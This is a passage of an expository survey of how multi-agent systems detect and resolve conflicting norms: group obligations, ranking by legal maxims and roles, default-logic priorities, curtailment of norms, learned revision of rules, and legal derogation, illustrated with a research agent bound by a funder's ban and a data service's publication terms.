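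| Prisoner 1 confesses | 3 and 0 (average 1.5) | 1 and 1 (average 1) |

In her own interest, prisoner 1 ought to confess, because she gets 3 rather than 2 if the other prisoner stays silent, and 1 rather than 0 if the other confesses. In the interest of the pair, she ought to stay silent, because the pair's average is then 2 rather than 1.5 if the other stays silent, and 1.5 rather than 1 if the other confesses. She cannot meet both obligations. The pair, acting together in its own interest, ought to ensure that both stay silent, which conflicts with what each prisoner ought to do in her own interest.

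The two self-interested obligations do not conflict with each other. The prisoners can both fulfil their obligations by confessing, even though both would have been better off if they had stayed silent.

A small change in the payoffs produces a group obligation that doesn't determine what either member should do. Suppose a prisoner who confesses alone gets 6 instead of 3. The average is now 3 when exactly one confesses, 2 when neither does and 1 when both do. The pair, acting in its own interest, ought to ensure that exactly one prisoner confesses. But prisoner 1, deciding alone in the pair's interest, should confess if the other stays silent and stay silent if the other confesses. Neither option dominates, so she is not obliged to do either. The two prisoners have to decide who will confess before they can act on the pair's obligation, much as the class has to decide who will clean the windows.

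Tamminga and Hindriks distinguish an agent's individual obligations from the obligations it has as a member of a group. Propagation, which copies the group's norm to each member, does not make this distinction.

### When groups can conflict

In Kooi and Tamminga's logic, obligations cannot conflict if they concern a single group and a single interest. If the group ought to ensure φ and ought to ensure ψ, then it ought to ensure both, and since "ought" implies "can", it is able to. With two groups or two interests, conflicts can arise, and Kooi and Tamminga specify exactly when. For finite sets of options, much of this follows from the definitions above.

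The obligations of two groups can conflict only if at least one agent belongs to both, like the soldier and the reviewer, who each have two roles. This holds whatever interests the groups serve. Each group has an option that guarantees what it ought to ensure, and if the groups share no members, the model allows any option of one to occur together with any option of the other, so both can meet their obligations.

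A group also cannot conflict with a larger group that contains it when both serve the same interest. If a best plan for the larger group included a dominated option for the smaller group, replacing that option with one that dominates it would leave the plan at least as good. So the larger group always has a best plan in which the smaller group chooses an undominated option.

Groups that merely overlap can conflict even when everyone wants the same thing. Suppose Ben is a helicopter pilot who can fly from a northern base, where Ana is the dispatcher, or from a southern base, where Cleo is. A flight needs the dispatcher at the base it leaves from, and brings back one stranded worker. If the other dispatcher is also on duty to watch the weather, it brings back two. All three agents care only about the number of workers saved:

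| Dispatchers on duty | Ben flies from the north | Ben flies from the south |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Cleo | 2 | 2 |
| Ana only | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Ana and Ben, as a crew, do not control whether Cleo reports for duty. Their only undominated option is for Ana to report and Ben to fly from the north, which saves one worker if Cleo does not report and two if she does. By the same reasoning, Ben and Cleo ought to ensure that Cleo reports and Ben flies from the south. Ben belongs to both crews but cannot help fulfil both obligations. The conflict disappears if all three act as one group, because they then ought to ensure that both dispatchers report, and Ben can fly from either base.

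A program that compares written rules cannot detect this conflict, because no rule tells Ben where to fly. The conflict comes from how the agents are grouped, so letting the three of them coordinate would resolve it without rewriting or ranking norms.

The approach cannot represent a single rulebook that contradicts itself, because under it one group serving one interest never has a conflict. It also needs a utility for every outcome, which contracts do not usually supply. If publication would harm the funder, the approach can represent the research agent's problem as a conflict between two interests, in which the agent ought to withhold the data in the funder's interest and publish it in the non-profit's. But the funder's ban holds even if publication would do the funder no harm, or some good. The two interests would then agree, and the agent would still be in breach of one contract or the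 other.

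## Resolving conflicts by ranking norms

An agent that cannot follow two norms at once can follow the more important one. Most of the resolution methods that Santos and colleagues surveyed work this way, and there is a strong case for it. Once the norms have ranks, resolving a conflict only means comparing two of them, whereas the algorithms Vasconcelos and colleagues use to rewrite conflicting norms take exponential time in the worst case. If the ranks are public, anyone can work out in advance which norm an agent will follow. Courts also settle conflicts between laws by ranking them, so designers can borrow rules that lawyers have already tried.

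Perhaps the best argument for ranking norms is that the losing norm stays in force. The research agent's funder forbids all expense claims and then permits claims for travel. If the permission outranks the ban, the agent may claim a train fare, but it still may not claim the commercial firm's fee. Nobody has to edit the ban, or restore it if the funder later withdraws the permission. Olson and colleagues make this point against methods that rewrite norms, because a long chain of interdependent edits is hard to maintain.

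Designers similarly rank an agent's desires against its obligations, one institution's rules against another's before revising them, and a developer's instructions to a language model against a user's.

### Three legal maxims

Most rankings of norms rely on one or more of three maxims:

- *Lex superior*: prefer the norm that comes from the higher authority.
- *Lex posterior*: prefer the more recent norm.
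- *Lex specialis*: prefer the more specific norm.

Only lex specialis resolves the conflict over travel claims. Both norms come from the same funder and contract, but the permission covers one kind of claim and the ban covers all of them.

The research agent's main problem is harder. It accepted the non-profit's terms after it signed the funder's contract, so lex posterior favours publishing. So does lex specialis, because the duty to publish covers only the data sent for analysis and the ban covers all data. Lex superior gives no answer, since nobody has authority over both organisations. (A program that had only the two formal entries could not apply any of the maxims. Both norms entered the system at time 1, both cover any data, and neither names its issuer.)

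Small changes to the story make the maxims disagree:

| Situation | Lex superior | Lex posterior | Lex specialis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts the service's terms after the funder's | No answer | Publish | Publish |
| The funder then reissues its ban | No answer | Withhold | Publish |
| The service's terms are later, but the funder's rules have the force of law | Withhold | Publish | Publish |

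A designer who uses more than one maxim therefore has to rank the maxims too. Santos and colleagues describe a method by García-Camino and colleagues that uses recency, specificity and a number for each norm's importance. The method sometimes has to apply several of these criteria in turn, and it works only if the designer has ranked them all.

The top row of the table is also suspect, because if later and more specific norms always take precedence, an agent can escape any ban by signing a new contract that requires the forbidden act. Santos and colleagues report that OWL-POLAR, the ontology-based system, restricts two of the maxims, which prevents this. It allows lex posterior only when the same authority issued both norms, because the order in which different authorities act can be misleading. It allows lex specialis only when both norms belong to the same organisation and the narrower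 one can count as an exception to the wider one.

These limits sensibly guard against such escapes, but they leave the research agent with no answer, because the funder and the non-profit are separate issuers and separate organisations. The maxims work well within one rulebook, as with the travel claims, but most conflicts in open systems are between norms from different rulebooks.

### Ranking roles and regulations

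A designer can rank the sources of the norms directly instead of using the maxims. In Cholvy and Cuppens's 1995 logic of roles, a "judgment of priorities" puts the roles in a total order. The Christian soldier ought to obey his orders to kill if soldier ranks above Christian, and ought not to if the ranking is reversed. Santos and colleagues note that the judgment may depend on the individual, especially in moral dilemmas, or follow from a hierarchy of roles.

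A ranking of 20 roles settles which role takes priority in all 190 pairs, however many norms each role carries. But the method is crude, because every norm of the higher role outranks every norm of the lower one. If soldier ranks above Christian, an order to polish one's boots takes precedence over a Christian duty to help someone who is injured.

In 1998 Cholvy and Cuppens extended the approach to whole regulations with a logic called FUSION. In one of their examples, a general regulation for people who are eating forbids them to eat with their fingers and requires them to put their napkins on their laps. A second regulation permits people eating asparagus to use their fingers. If the asparagus regulation ranks higher, people eating asparagus may use their fingers but must still use their napkins, because the asparagus regulation has no norm about napkins. If the general regulation ranks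 higher, they must use their napkins and may not eat with their fingers.

FUSION cannot merge regulations that contain choices. Suppose the higher regulation obliges someone to do a or b, but under the lower one, neither is obligatory. The merged regulation then contains the obligation to do a or b and the denials of both obligations, and these three norms together are contradictory. The ranking doesn't help, because neither denial contradicts the higher regulation by itself.

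The 1995 logic's assumption that each role is free of conflict is also doubtful. In *Normative Conflict Management with Default Logic*, Giannikis and Daskalopulu (2007) consider it unrealistic for many applications. In their example of an electronic marketplace, a wholesaler can be both permitted and forbidden to deliver to the same retailer, depending on what it assumes about the retailer's debts. Ranking roles cannot settle that conflict because only one role is involved.

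Ranking roles in advance is also difficult because the designer has to anticipate every combination of roles that one agent might play. Criado, Black and Luck point out in *A Coherence Maximisation Process For Solving Normative Inconsistencies* that agents may play different roles while they are running, and sometimes several at once.

### Nested and intersecting scopes

NoA, the architecture for agents that choose among ready-made plans, uses the scopes of the norms to decide which maxim applies. It arranges the versions of an action in a graph, from the most general, such as shift(X, Y, Z), down to fully specified moves such as shift(a, r, u), which moves block a from r to u. A norm attached to one point in the graph applies to everything below it. Santos and colleagues describe four rules for conflicts between permissions and prohibitions:

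- NoA treats any action as permitted unless a norm prohibits it. An explicit norm overrides this implicit permission.
- If a permission and a prohibition have the same scope, the more recent one wins.
- If one scope lies inside the other, the narrower norm wins.
- If the scopes only intersect, the more recent norm wins.

An overriding norm has this effect only until it expires.

Suppose a NoA agent must not move block a, which rules out four of the eight possible moves. A permission to move a from r covers only two of those four moves and overrides the ban for both, whichever norm is older. A permission to move any block onto u covers two of the forbidden moves and two moves of block b. Its scope and the ban's only partly overlap, so the agent may move a onto u only if the permission is more recent than the ban.

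Applying these rules to one pair of norms at a time can produce a circular ranking. For example, the agent might receive two permissions on Monday, one to move block a from r and one to move any block from r to u. On Tuesday it receives two bans, one on moving a and one on moving any block onto u. All four norms apply to moving a from r to u.

1. The permission to move a from r is narrower than the ban on moving a, so it wins.
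2. The ban on moving a intersects the permission to move any block from r to u, and is more recent, so it wins.
3. The permission to move any block from r to u is narrower than the ban on moving blocks onto u, so it wins.
4. The ban on moving blocks onto u intersects the permission to move a from r, and is more recent, so it wins.

Each norm is overridden by one of the others, so the agent cannot tell whether it may make the move. A fixed order of authority would avoid this, because a ranking by a single criterion cannot be circular. NoA's designers considered using the issuer's power to settle intersecting conflicts but did not develop the idea.

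The four rules do not cover a clash between an obligation and a prohibition, so they cannot settle the research agent's problem.

### Priorities as default rules

Some designers express both the norms and their priorities in a logic that allows exceptions. Giannikis and Daskalopulu use default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980. A default rule has three parts, written P : J / C. If P holds, and J is consistent with everything known so far, the agent may conclude C. For example:

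- order : becomes a regular client / must deliver
- order : known debtor / must not deliver

When an order arrives from an unfamiliar retailer, the wholesaler can apply the upper rule by assuming that the retailer will become a regular client, or the lower rule by assuming that the retailer is a known debtor. The wholesaler knows nothing that rules out either assumption, so it may end up with both an obligation and a prohibition.

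Following a method by Gerhard Brewka, Giannikis and Daskalopulu write the priorities as default rules too, so an agent can work them out as circumstances change. The research agent's problem makes a small example. Dataset d belongs to the project, and the agent has sent it to the free service. Dataset e also belongs to the project, but the agent has kept it. There are three rules:

- r1: project(D) : F publish(D) / F publish(D)
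- r2: sent(D) : O publish(D) / O publish(D)
- r3: later(r2, r1) : r2 < r1 / r2 < r1

Here r2 < r1 means that r2 takes priority over r1. We also require that the agent not conclude both O publish(D) and F publish(D) for the same data.

1. For dataset d, the conditions of both r1 and r2 hold.
2. If the agent starts with r1, it concludes F publish(d), which blocks r2. If it starts with r2, it concludes O publish(d), which blocks r1. Without a priority, the theory has two possible sets of conclusions, which logicians call extensions.
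3. The agent accepted the service's terms later, so r3 gives r2 priority. Only the extension with O publish(d) remains.
4. For dataset e, the condition of r2 does not hold. The agent applies r1 and concludes F publish(e).

So the agent must publish d and must not publish e. The funder's ban has lost one case and is otherwise intact.

If the funder's rules have the force of law, we can add a rule r4 that gives priority to the higher authority. r4 yields r1 < r2, which contradicts r3, so there are two extensions again. A further rule that ranks r4 above r3 resolves the conflict, and the agent concludes F publish(d). These additions leave r1 and r2 unchanged. But the conclusion binds only the agent that draws it. The non-profit never agreed to the priority rules and can still treat the missing data as a breach of its terms.

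The method leaves open which priority rules to write. In Giannikis and Daskalopulu, in *Normative Conflicts*, a wholesaler owes deliveries to two retailers and cannot make both at the same time. Let us say that the order from a regular client came on day 1 and is due by day 20. The delivery to the other retailer makes up for an earlier failure. That duty arose on day 5 and is due by day 10. Four reasonable criteria split evenly:

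| Criterion | Delivery with priority |
|---|---|
| Older obligation first | Regular client |
| Regular clients first | Regular client |
| Shorter deadline first | Other retailer |
| Repairs before ordinary duties | Other retailer |

Preferring older obligations is the reverse of lex posterior. This makes sense for orders in a queue, where a new order is not meant to replace an old one, but it shows that whether the older or the newer norm should prevail depends on the kind of norm. The two obligations in the example also may not conflict. If each delivery takes a few days, the wholesaler can serve the other retailer by day 10 and the regular client by day 20.

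Giannikis and Daskalopulu also suggest ranking rules by how much they assume. A cautious agent would prefer the rule with fewer assumptions, while a risk-taking agent would prefer the one with more. Two agents with the same contracts could then behave differently, so ranking would lose some of the predictability that makes it attractive.

Conditional norms cause trouble even when everyone agrees on the ranking. According to Hansen, in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, it has been difficult to provide a formal mechanism for resolving conflicts by priority, and he cites problems such as the "order puzzle". Puzzles of this sort arise when following a low-ranking norm activates a high-ranking one. Suppose a rescue commander has three orders, with the highest-ranking first:

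1. If the drones are flying, keep radio silence.
2. Report by radio every hour.
3. Fly the drones.

The highest order, which requires radio silence, does not apply at first because no drones are flying. If the commander works down the ranking of the orders that do apply, he commits himself to reporting by radio and then to flying the drones. The highest order then applies, and he is already committed to breaking it. He could have complied with the other two orders by ignoring the lowest and keeping the drones on the ground. A program that ranks conditional norms therefore has to check in advance which norms its choices will activate.

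### Does specificity settle real conflicts?

Olson and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that lex specialis is a "red herring", because it settles cases that were never conflicts. Their calculus models how an agent works out what someone wants from a series of instructions, each of which makes an act obligatory, optional or impermissible in some context. It separates what the speaker has said from what the agent infers the speaker believes.

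The inferences depend on which acts involve which others. If a → b means that anyone who does a also does b, then "help cook" → "cook". The calculus has the following rules of inheritance:

- Obligations pass upward. If a is obligatory and a → b, then b is obligatory. Someone who must wear a helmet must wear head protection.
- Prohibitions pass downward. If b is impermissible and a → b, then a is impermissible. Someone who must not cook must not help cook either.
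- If an act is optional, more general acts are not impermissible and more specific acts are not obligatory.

All of these inferences also hold in narrower contexts, so a duty to wear a helmet while cycling applies while cycling at night.

Each rule is a default, and later statements called defeaters can block its inference. An inference from an obligation to do *a* fails if the speaker has since denied that *a*, or anything more general, is obligatory. An inference from a prohibition fails if the speaker has since allowed or required an act at least as specific as the one in question, or an act whose specificity lies between that act and the one she prohibited. Saying that an act is obligatory counts as denying that it is impermissible, and saying that it is impermissible counts as denying that it is obligatory.

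For an obligation and a prohibition, the theorems give these results:

| Scope | Obligation stated first | Prohibition stated first |
|---|---|---|
| Same act: "must help cook", "cannot help cook" | Helping is forbidden | Helping is obligatory |
| Prohibition narrower: "must cook", "cannot cook vegetables" | Cooking vegetables is forbidden | Cooking vegetables is forbidden |
| Obligation narrower: "must help cook vegetables", "cannot cook vegetables" | Helping to cook vegetables is forbidden | Helping to cook vegetables is obligatory |

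The claim about lex specialis rests on the middle row. An obligation to cook does not carry over to more specific actions such as cooking vegetables, so the agent can comply with both norms by cooking something else. The two norms therefore do not conflict, even though the more specific one seems to prevail. Olson and colleagues also find no conflict when the scopes intersect, as with "must cook vegetables" and "cannot help cook", because the agent can cook the vegetables alone.

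They are right about these cases, for the same reason that the sensor could meet both its obligation and its prohibition. But the agent needs an alternative. If the sister forbids vegetables, then meat, then everything else in the kitchen, the agent could obey any one of these bans and still cook, but it could not obey them all and cook. The calculus has no rule that infers a ban on cooking from bans on every way of cooking, so it would not detect this conflict.

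In the bottom row, by contrast, the prohibition is the more general norm and the conflict is real. The calculus resolves it by recency. When the prohibition comes first, the later obligation makes an exception to it, which is also the result under lex specialis. When the prohibition comes last, it cancels the earlier obligation, which lex specialis would preserve. In these cases, then, the calculus applies lex posterior rather than explaining lex specialis away.

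That choice suits a sister who has changed her mind, but it suits contracts less well. If the funder reissued its general ban on claims next year without mentioning travel, the calculus would cancel the permission for travel. Lawyers usually presume the opposite, following the maxim *generalia specialibus non derogant* (general provisions do not override special ones). Olson and colleagues acknowledge that legal theory may treat norms as a set with no order in time, but they are interested in how one speaker's norms change. They leave merging norms from different people and institutions for later.

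The result can also depend on how someone encodes an obligation. Suppose one norm requires the agent to publish last year's data and another forbids it to publish patient data. If the agent can meet the obligation by publishing any of last year's data, the scopes only intersect and there is no conflict. If it must publish all of the data, and some of it concerns patients, then complying involves publishing patient data. The obligation is then the narrower norm, and the two norms conflict. If the ban comes later, it defeats everything inferred from the obligation, so the agent no longer has to publish even the records that don't concern patients.

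Olson and colleagues say their conclusion holds insofar as inheritance is a plausible principle. Strasser and colleagues include only a restricted form of inheritance in their conflict-tolerant logics.

### Changing norms as checks on plans

The same group has since built a planner that uses similar rules. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) imagine a user, Karli, who first forbids an agent to share her medical records. After she marries, she lets it tell her husband which prescriptions she takes. Once she has children, she requires it to share her health conditions with them. Each later instruction makes an exception to the ban. If she then repeats the ban, all the exceptions lapse.

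The planner uses norms as constraints on plans. A plan to share information has a precondition that Karli believes sharing it is permissible, and the agent carries out the plan only if it can prove this. The designer also chooses a default for acts that no instruction covers. "Prohibitive closure" forbids them, which suits private information, and "permissive closure" allows them, which suits harmless acts such as walking.

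The 2024 calculus could do without lex specialis only because its permissions were weak. Under the new rules, permissions pass downward, so permission to share medical records includes permission to share prescriptions. If Karli also forbids the agent to tell her husband about her prescriptions, the two norms now contradict each other, and the planner needs an explicit rule to resolve the conflict. Under that rule, a prohibition defeats a permission wherever they overlap, regardless of which came first, unless the prohibition covers everything the permission does. In that case the prohibition wins only if it is more recent. When the prohibition is narrower than the permission, the rule has the same effect as lex specialis. The group notes that its new rules would be unsound under the possible-worlds semantics behind the 2024 calculus.

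Olson and colleagues tested the planner in a chatbot called SocialBot, which learns people's preferences and who may be told about them. They wrote 1,536 short dialogues to cover the possible combinations of conflicting instructions, and SocialBot answered every one correctly. In one dialogue, Plato says that he likes juice and soda. He tells the bot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says that it may share his juice preferences. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is "I can't say."

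The perfect score shows that the program carries out the rules, but not that the rules capture what people mean, because the researchers supplied the correct answers themselves. Plato may well have meant juice as an exception to what he had just said, but the program refuses because his permission does not mention Socrates, so the scopes intersect and the prohibition takes precedence. The test also covered only one kind of action, and the planner needs background knowledge to work out which acts involve which others.

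A larger limitation is that the planner treats every obligation as a permission. When Karli demands that the agent share her health conditions with her children, the planner allows the agent to share them but gives it no reason to. Every clash between an obligation and a prohibition therefore becomes the weaker conflict between a permission and a prohibition. The planner also checks a plan against only one person's norms at a time and cannot weigh them against another's, so it could check the research agent's plan against the funder's wishes or the non-profit's, but not both.

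## Resolving conflicts by rewriting norms

A ranking settles a conflict without removing it. When the permission for travel overrides the funder's ban on expense claims, the contract still forbids all claims, so the same conflict recurs with each travel claim. Every agent that reads the contract also has to know the ranking to work out what it may do. If somebody amends the ban to cover all claims except travel, the two norms no longer conflict, and an agent can apply the ban correctly without knowing the ranking. Rewriting also corrects bad drafting, which a ranking leaves in place. A rule that exceptions often override was probably too broad to begin with.

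### Cutting the overlap out of a norm

Vasconcelos and colleagues rewrite norms by curtailment, which means adding constraints to one of two conflicting norms so that their scopes no longer overlap. Once the program knows which norm to preserve, it proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the constraints of the preserved norm one at a time and negates each of them.
2. For each negated constraint, it makes a copy of the other norm and adds the negated constraint to the copy.
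3. It discards any copy whose constraints cannot all hold together.
4. It replaces the original norm with all the copies that remain.

This works because an action falls outside the preserved norm if it fails any of that norm's constraints. "Not (a and b)" is the same as "not a, or not b". The norm format has no "or", so each alternative becomes a separate norm.

In the sensor example, the prohibition covers X from 5 to 60 and Y from 15 to 40. If the program preserves the obligation, it gets four copies of the prohibition:

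| Constraint of the obligation | Negation | What the copy forbids |
|---|---|---|
| X ≥ 10 | X < 10 | X from 5 to below 10, Y from 15 to 40 |
| X ≤ 50 | X > 50 | X from above 50 to 60, Y from 15 to 40 |
| Y ≥ 5 | Y < 5 | Nothing, because the prohibition starts at Y = 15 |
| Y ≤ 45 | Y > 45 | Nothing, because the prohibition stops at Y = 40 |

The prohibition still applies in two strips, one on each side of the obligation's area. On a grid of whole numbers, this reduces it from 1,456 positions to 390. Keeping only one strip would also avoid conflict, but it would lift the ban on positions outside the obligation's area.

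The method can cut by agent and role as well as by position, because the program first writes every term of a norm as a constraint. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of a ban on deploying sensor s1 where X is 100 and Y is above 50, which applies to everyone. A permission allows agent ag1, in role r1, to deploy it where X is 100 and Y is above 100. The permission has five constraints (agent, role, sensor, X and Y), so the program makes five copies of the ban. Two are empty, since no deployment can both use s1 and not use it, or be both at X = 100 and elsewhere. The other three forbid deployment:

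- by any agent other than ag1,
- in any role other than r1,
- at any Y above 50 and up to 100.

Without the copy about roles, ag1 could deploy the sensor above Y = 100 in any of its roles, although the permission covers only r1.

Kollingbaum and colleagues apply the same procedure to toy blocks. A ban on moving block a conflicts with a permission to move a from r, so curtailment narrows the ban to moving a from anywhere except r. NoA's rule that the narrower norm takes precedence would allow the same moves, but curtailment writes the exception into the ban itself.

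Curtailment treats all three modalities alike, but splitting an obligation that one action can fulfil can require the agent to do more. Suppose the program preserves the prohibition in the sensor example and curtails the obligation. This leaves two obligations, one with Y from 5 to below 15 and the other with Y from above 40 to 45. Together they cover the same 615 positions that were already open to the agent. Under the compliance test in the same paper, however, each obligation needs its own action, so the agent must now deploy the same sensor twice instead of once. Splitting a prohibition does not cause this problem, because obeying all the pieces is the same as obeying what is left of the original.

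Another weakness is that curtailment narrows a norm's values but not its times. Each copy keeps the original start and expiry, while the conflict test requires only that the two norms' periods overlap. If the obligation to deploy the sensor expired at time 10 and the prohibition ran until time 1000, the prohibition would lose 1,066 positions for its whole period unless somebody removed the expired obligation. Splitting the prohibition by time as well as by value would avoid this.

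Santos and colleagues report that an agent using OWL-POLAR, the ontology-based system, can instead search for a plan that causes one of the conflicting norms to expire. If the funder's ban ended once the funder accepted the final report, the research agent could submit the report first and publish the data afterwards, without anyone having to edit either contract. But the search is PSPACE-complete in the worst case, so a hard case can take impractically long.

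### Deciding which norm gives way

Curtailment can remove the overlap from either norm, so there must be a way to choose which one to narrow. In their first version, Vasconcelos and colleagues always curtailed the prohibition, to keep the agents' choices as open as possible. This default is risky because prohibitions often protect something. In the rescue mission, the default exempts the commander's flight to (40, 50) from the ban on flying helicopters, which resolves the conflict even though the weather is still bad. Vasconcelos and colleagues sensibly let the commander decide whether to accept the exemption.

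Later versions use curtailment policies. A policy consists of two patterns and a set of constraints. When a pair of conflicting norms matches the patterns and satisfies the constraints, the program curtails the norm that matches the first pattern and preserves the other. Policies can express two of the legal maxims:

- For lex posterior, the constraint is that the curtailed norm entered the system before the preserved one.
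- For lex superior, each norm also names the authority to whom the agent must answer. The designer puts the roles in order, such as commander, lieutenant, sergeant and soldier, and the norm with the weaker authority behind it gives way.

A policy can also be much narrower than a maxim. Kollingbaum and colleagues give one that applies to only one action, with later permissions for that action taking precedence over earlier prohibitions on it.

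Rewriting conflicting norms still requires the designer to rank them by importance. The program uses the ranking to change a norm's text instead of consulting the ranking each time an agent acts.

### Adopting and removing norms

A new norm may conflict with several old ones, and the pieces of a curtailed norm may conflict with other norms. The 2009 algorithm of Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore keeps a working set that initially contains only the new norm. The algorithm assumes that the old norms do not conflict with one another.

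1. The program compares each norm in the working set with each old norm.
2. If two conflict and a policy requires the old norm to yield, the program replaces the old norm with its pieces.
3. Otherwise it curtails the norm from the working set and puts the pieces back in the set for another round.
4. When a norm in the working set conflicts with nothing, the program moves it to the result.
5. When the working set is empty, the program adds the old norms, some of them now curtailed, to the result.

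If no policy covers a conflict, the older norm takes precedence by default in step 3, which is the reverse of lex posterior. A designer who forgets to write a policy therefore gives the advantage to whoever wrote a norm first.

Step 3 can also produce exponentially many pieces. If the new norm conflicts with n old norms that have c constraints each, the first comparison can split it into c pieces, the next can split each of those into c, and so on up to cⁿ. With ten old norms and four constraints each, that is 1,048,576 pieces. Rewriting the old norms instead produces only n × c pieces, or 40 in this example. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider the worst case unlikely, since a new norm will rarely conflict with every old one. They suggest capping the size of the working set and dividing the norms among separate activities, such as registration and an auction, so that no single collection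 grows too large.

The version of the algorithm that Kollingbaum and colleagues published in 2007 has two errors and should not be implemented as printed. Suppose a system bans deployment in a western area and an eastern area, then adopts a permission that overlaps both. A policy requires the bans to be cut back where they overlap the permission. The algorithm first builds a result from the original collection of norms, with the western ban cut back. For the eastern ban, it starts again from the original collection and overwrites that result, so the final collection contains the full western ban, which still conflicts with the permission. The second error occurs when the new norm conflicts with no existing norm. The result then remains the empty set it started as, and the system loses all its norms. The working copies in the 2009 version prevent both errors.

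Deleting the obligation to deploy the sensor would leave the prohibition in two strips, with an unintended, unregulated gap between them. The system therefore stores every norm it has adopted, along with the state of the collection just before each adoption. To remove a norm, it goes back to the state before that norm was adopted and adopts all the later norms again in order. The prohibition then regains its full area. This too takes exponential time in the worst case, when the norm to be removed is the oldest. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest allowing removal only for the most recent norms.

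The history is a fair answer to Olson and colleagues' complaint that chains of edits are hard to maintain, because nobody has to untangle the edits by hand. But it also shows how close curtailment is to ranking, since the system keeps the original norms and the policies and can compute the curtailed norms from them at any time. The curtailed collection is in effect a ranking computed in advance and stored for quick reference.

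### What happens to the funder's ban

The research agent's two norms, in their formal notation, have no constraints except the ones the program adds when it writes out the variables. Negating those constraints produces copies that apply only to a dataset different from every dataset, or to an agent different from every agent. No action fits, so every copy is empty. If the policy favours the obligation, the funder's ban on publishing disappears entirely, for all agents, roles and data until time 1000, including data that had nothing to do with the free service.

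The damage would be smaller if the encoding of the service's terms named the principal investigator and dataset d. Leaving roles aside, the ban would then become two narrower bans. One would forbid everyone except the investigator from publishing anything, and the other would forbid everyone from publishing any data except d. Together they would forbid everything the funder forbade except the investigator publishing d, which the service requires.

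Even so, a policy that decides which norm yields has to be adopted by somebody with authority over both sides. A university has that authority over its institutes, so such a policy can work within one organisation. Nobody has it over the funder and the non-profit, and the funder could reasonably question the program's right to amend its contract. Deleting the ban changes only the system's copy of the contract, and the funder can still enforce the copy it signed unless it agrees to the amendment. A designer could protect the funder with a policy that curtails the obligation instead, but that would remove the non-profit's terms, and the non-profit could raise the same objection.

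### Revising the lower institution's rules

Where one institution does stand above another, the lower one is the natural place to make changes. Li and colleagues, whose work from 2013 and 2014 Santos and colleagues include in their survey, automate such changes with inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules consistent with a set of examples. In outline, it works like this:

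1. The program goes through possible sequences of events, or traces, and works out what each institution permits and requires along the way.
2. It picks out the traces in which the two institutions conflict.
3. It passes these to the learner as negative examples, meaning results that the revised rules must no longer produce.
4. The learner looks for changes to the lower institution's rules that eliminate the negative examples, and chooses the smallest.

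For example, the university permits professors to issue calls for papers, but its institute forbids John to issue any. The conflict appears in a trace where John becomes a professor and then issues a call. The learner could resolve it by deleting the institute's ban or by adding a condition that exempts calls the university has approved.

Working with traces has an advantage over curtailment, which handles only norms about single actions, because a trace can show that a rule takes effect as a result of something that happened earlier. Its weakness is how it measures the size of a change, since the smallest edit to a text can greatly change what people may do. If deleting a rule and adding a condition each count as one edit, the learner won't favor adding the condition, even though that would preserve most of the ban.

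Corapi and colleagues (2011) and Athakravi and colleagues (2012) also use inductive logic programming to create and revise norms. In *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) note that these methods require a human developer to supply the traces and to state the system's objectives in the same language as its norms.

### What it means to repeal a norm

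Logicians were studying minimal changes to rulebooks well before anyone built these programs. Around 1981, the legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón and the logician David Makinson analysed derogation, the removal of a norm from a legal code. Derogation is difficult when the code implies a norm that nobody has written in it. Suppose a university requires every professor to sit on a committee, and every committee member to come in on Mondays. Professors must therefore come in on Mondays. A legislator who wants to abolish that duty has no sentence to delete, and must give up one of the two rules that imply it. Logic alone does not determine which one, so Alchourrón and Makinson also relied on ranking, using an ordering of the regulations to guide the choice.

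The same problem arises for a person who gives up a belief that follows from several others. In 1985 Alchourrón, Makinson and the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors published a general theory of such changes, which became the standard starting point for research on belief revision.

However, treating a legal code like a set of beliefs leaves out time. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo, who model legal change in a logic of defeasible rules, distinguish abrogation from annulment. Abrogation ends a norm from some date onwards and leaves its past effects in place. Annulment removes the norm as if it had never been in force. Suppose an agent claims a forbidden expense on day 10 and the funder withdraws the ban on day 20. The claim remains a breach if the funder abrogates the ban, but not if the funder annuls it.

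Curtailment resembles annulment, though its designers do not discuss this. Suppose an agent deploys the sensor at (20, 20) at time 3, in breach of the prohibition, and the system adopts the obligation at time 5. The two surviving strips of the prohibition keep its original start time, and neither contains (20, 20), so the system finds no breach when it next checks its record of actions. A fine that an authority has already imposed stays on the record, because the system stores sanctions as actions. A designer who wants abrogation would have to keep the old prohibition for times before 5 and apply the curtailed version from time 5 on.

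### Revising norms from observed behaviour

The methods described so far rewrite a norm because it conflicts with another. A norm may also need rewriting because it fails to serve its purpose. A program cannot read that purpose from the norm's text, but it can learn something about the purpose from records of behaviour if someone has marked which behaviour was acceptable.

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply this idea to traffic. A motorway authority may want clean air and short journeys. It can limit drivers' speed, but it cannot simply forbid them to be slow or to pollute, since much of that is outside their control. Each norm has a condition that activates it, a state that it then forbids, and a deadline that ends it. For example, a car that enters the second kilometre must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches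 the seventh.

The program receives a trace of each vehicle's journey, labelled "positive" or "negative" with no reason given. An ideal norm would be one that every negative journey violates and no positive journey does.

Such a norm may not exist. Dell'Anna and colleagues showed in 2021 that no norm of this form can allow the trace (s₁, s₂, s₃) and forbid (s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃). The traces differ only in how long the agent stays in the first state, and these norms can regulate the order of states but not the time spent in each.

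Finding out whether an ideal norm exists is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed norm quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For prohibitions, the proof translates 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a question about norms. The puzzle is to make every clause in a list true, where each clause offers three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true".

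1. The traces force the norm to start at a state s and to forbid a state t.
2. Each variable x has two states, u for "x is true" and v for "x is false". The norm has to treat some of these states as deadlines.
3. The positive trace (s, v, u, t) must not violate the norm, so u or v has to be a deadline.
4. The negative trace (s, v, t, s, u, t) must violate it, so u and v cannot both be deadlines. Exactly one of them is, and this fixes the value of x.
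5. Each clause becomes a positive trace that runs from s to t through the states for its three alternatives. At least one of them has to be a deadline, so at least one alternative is true.

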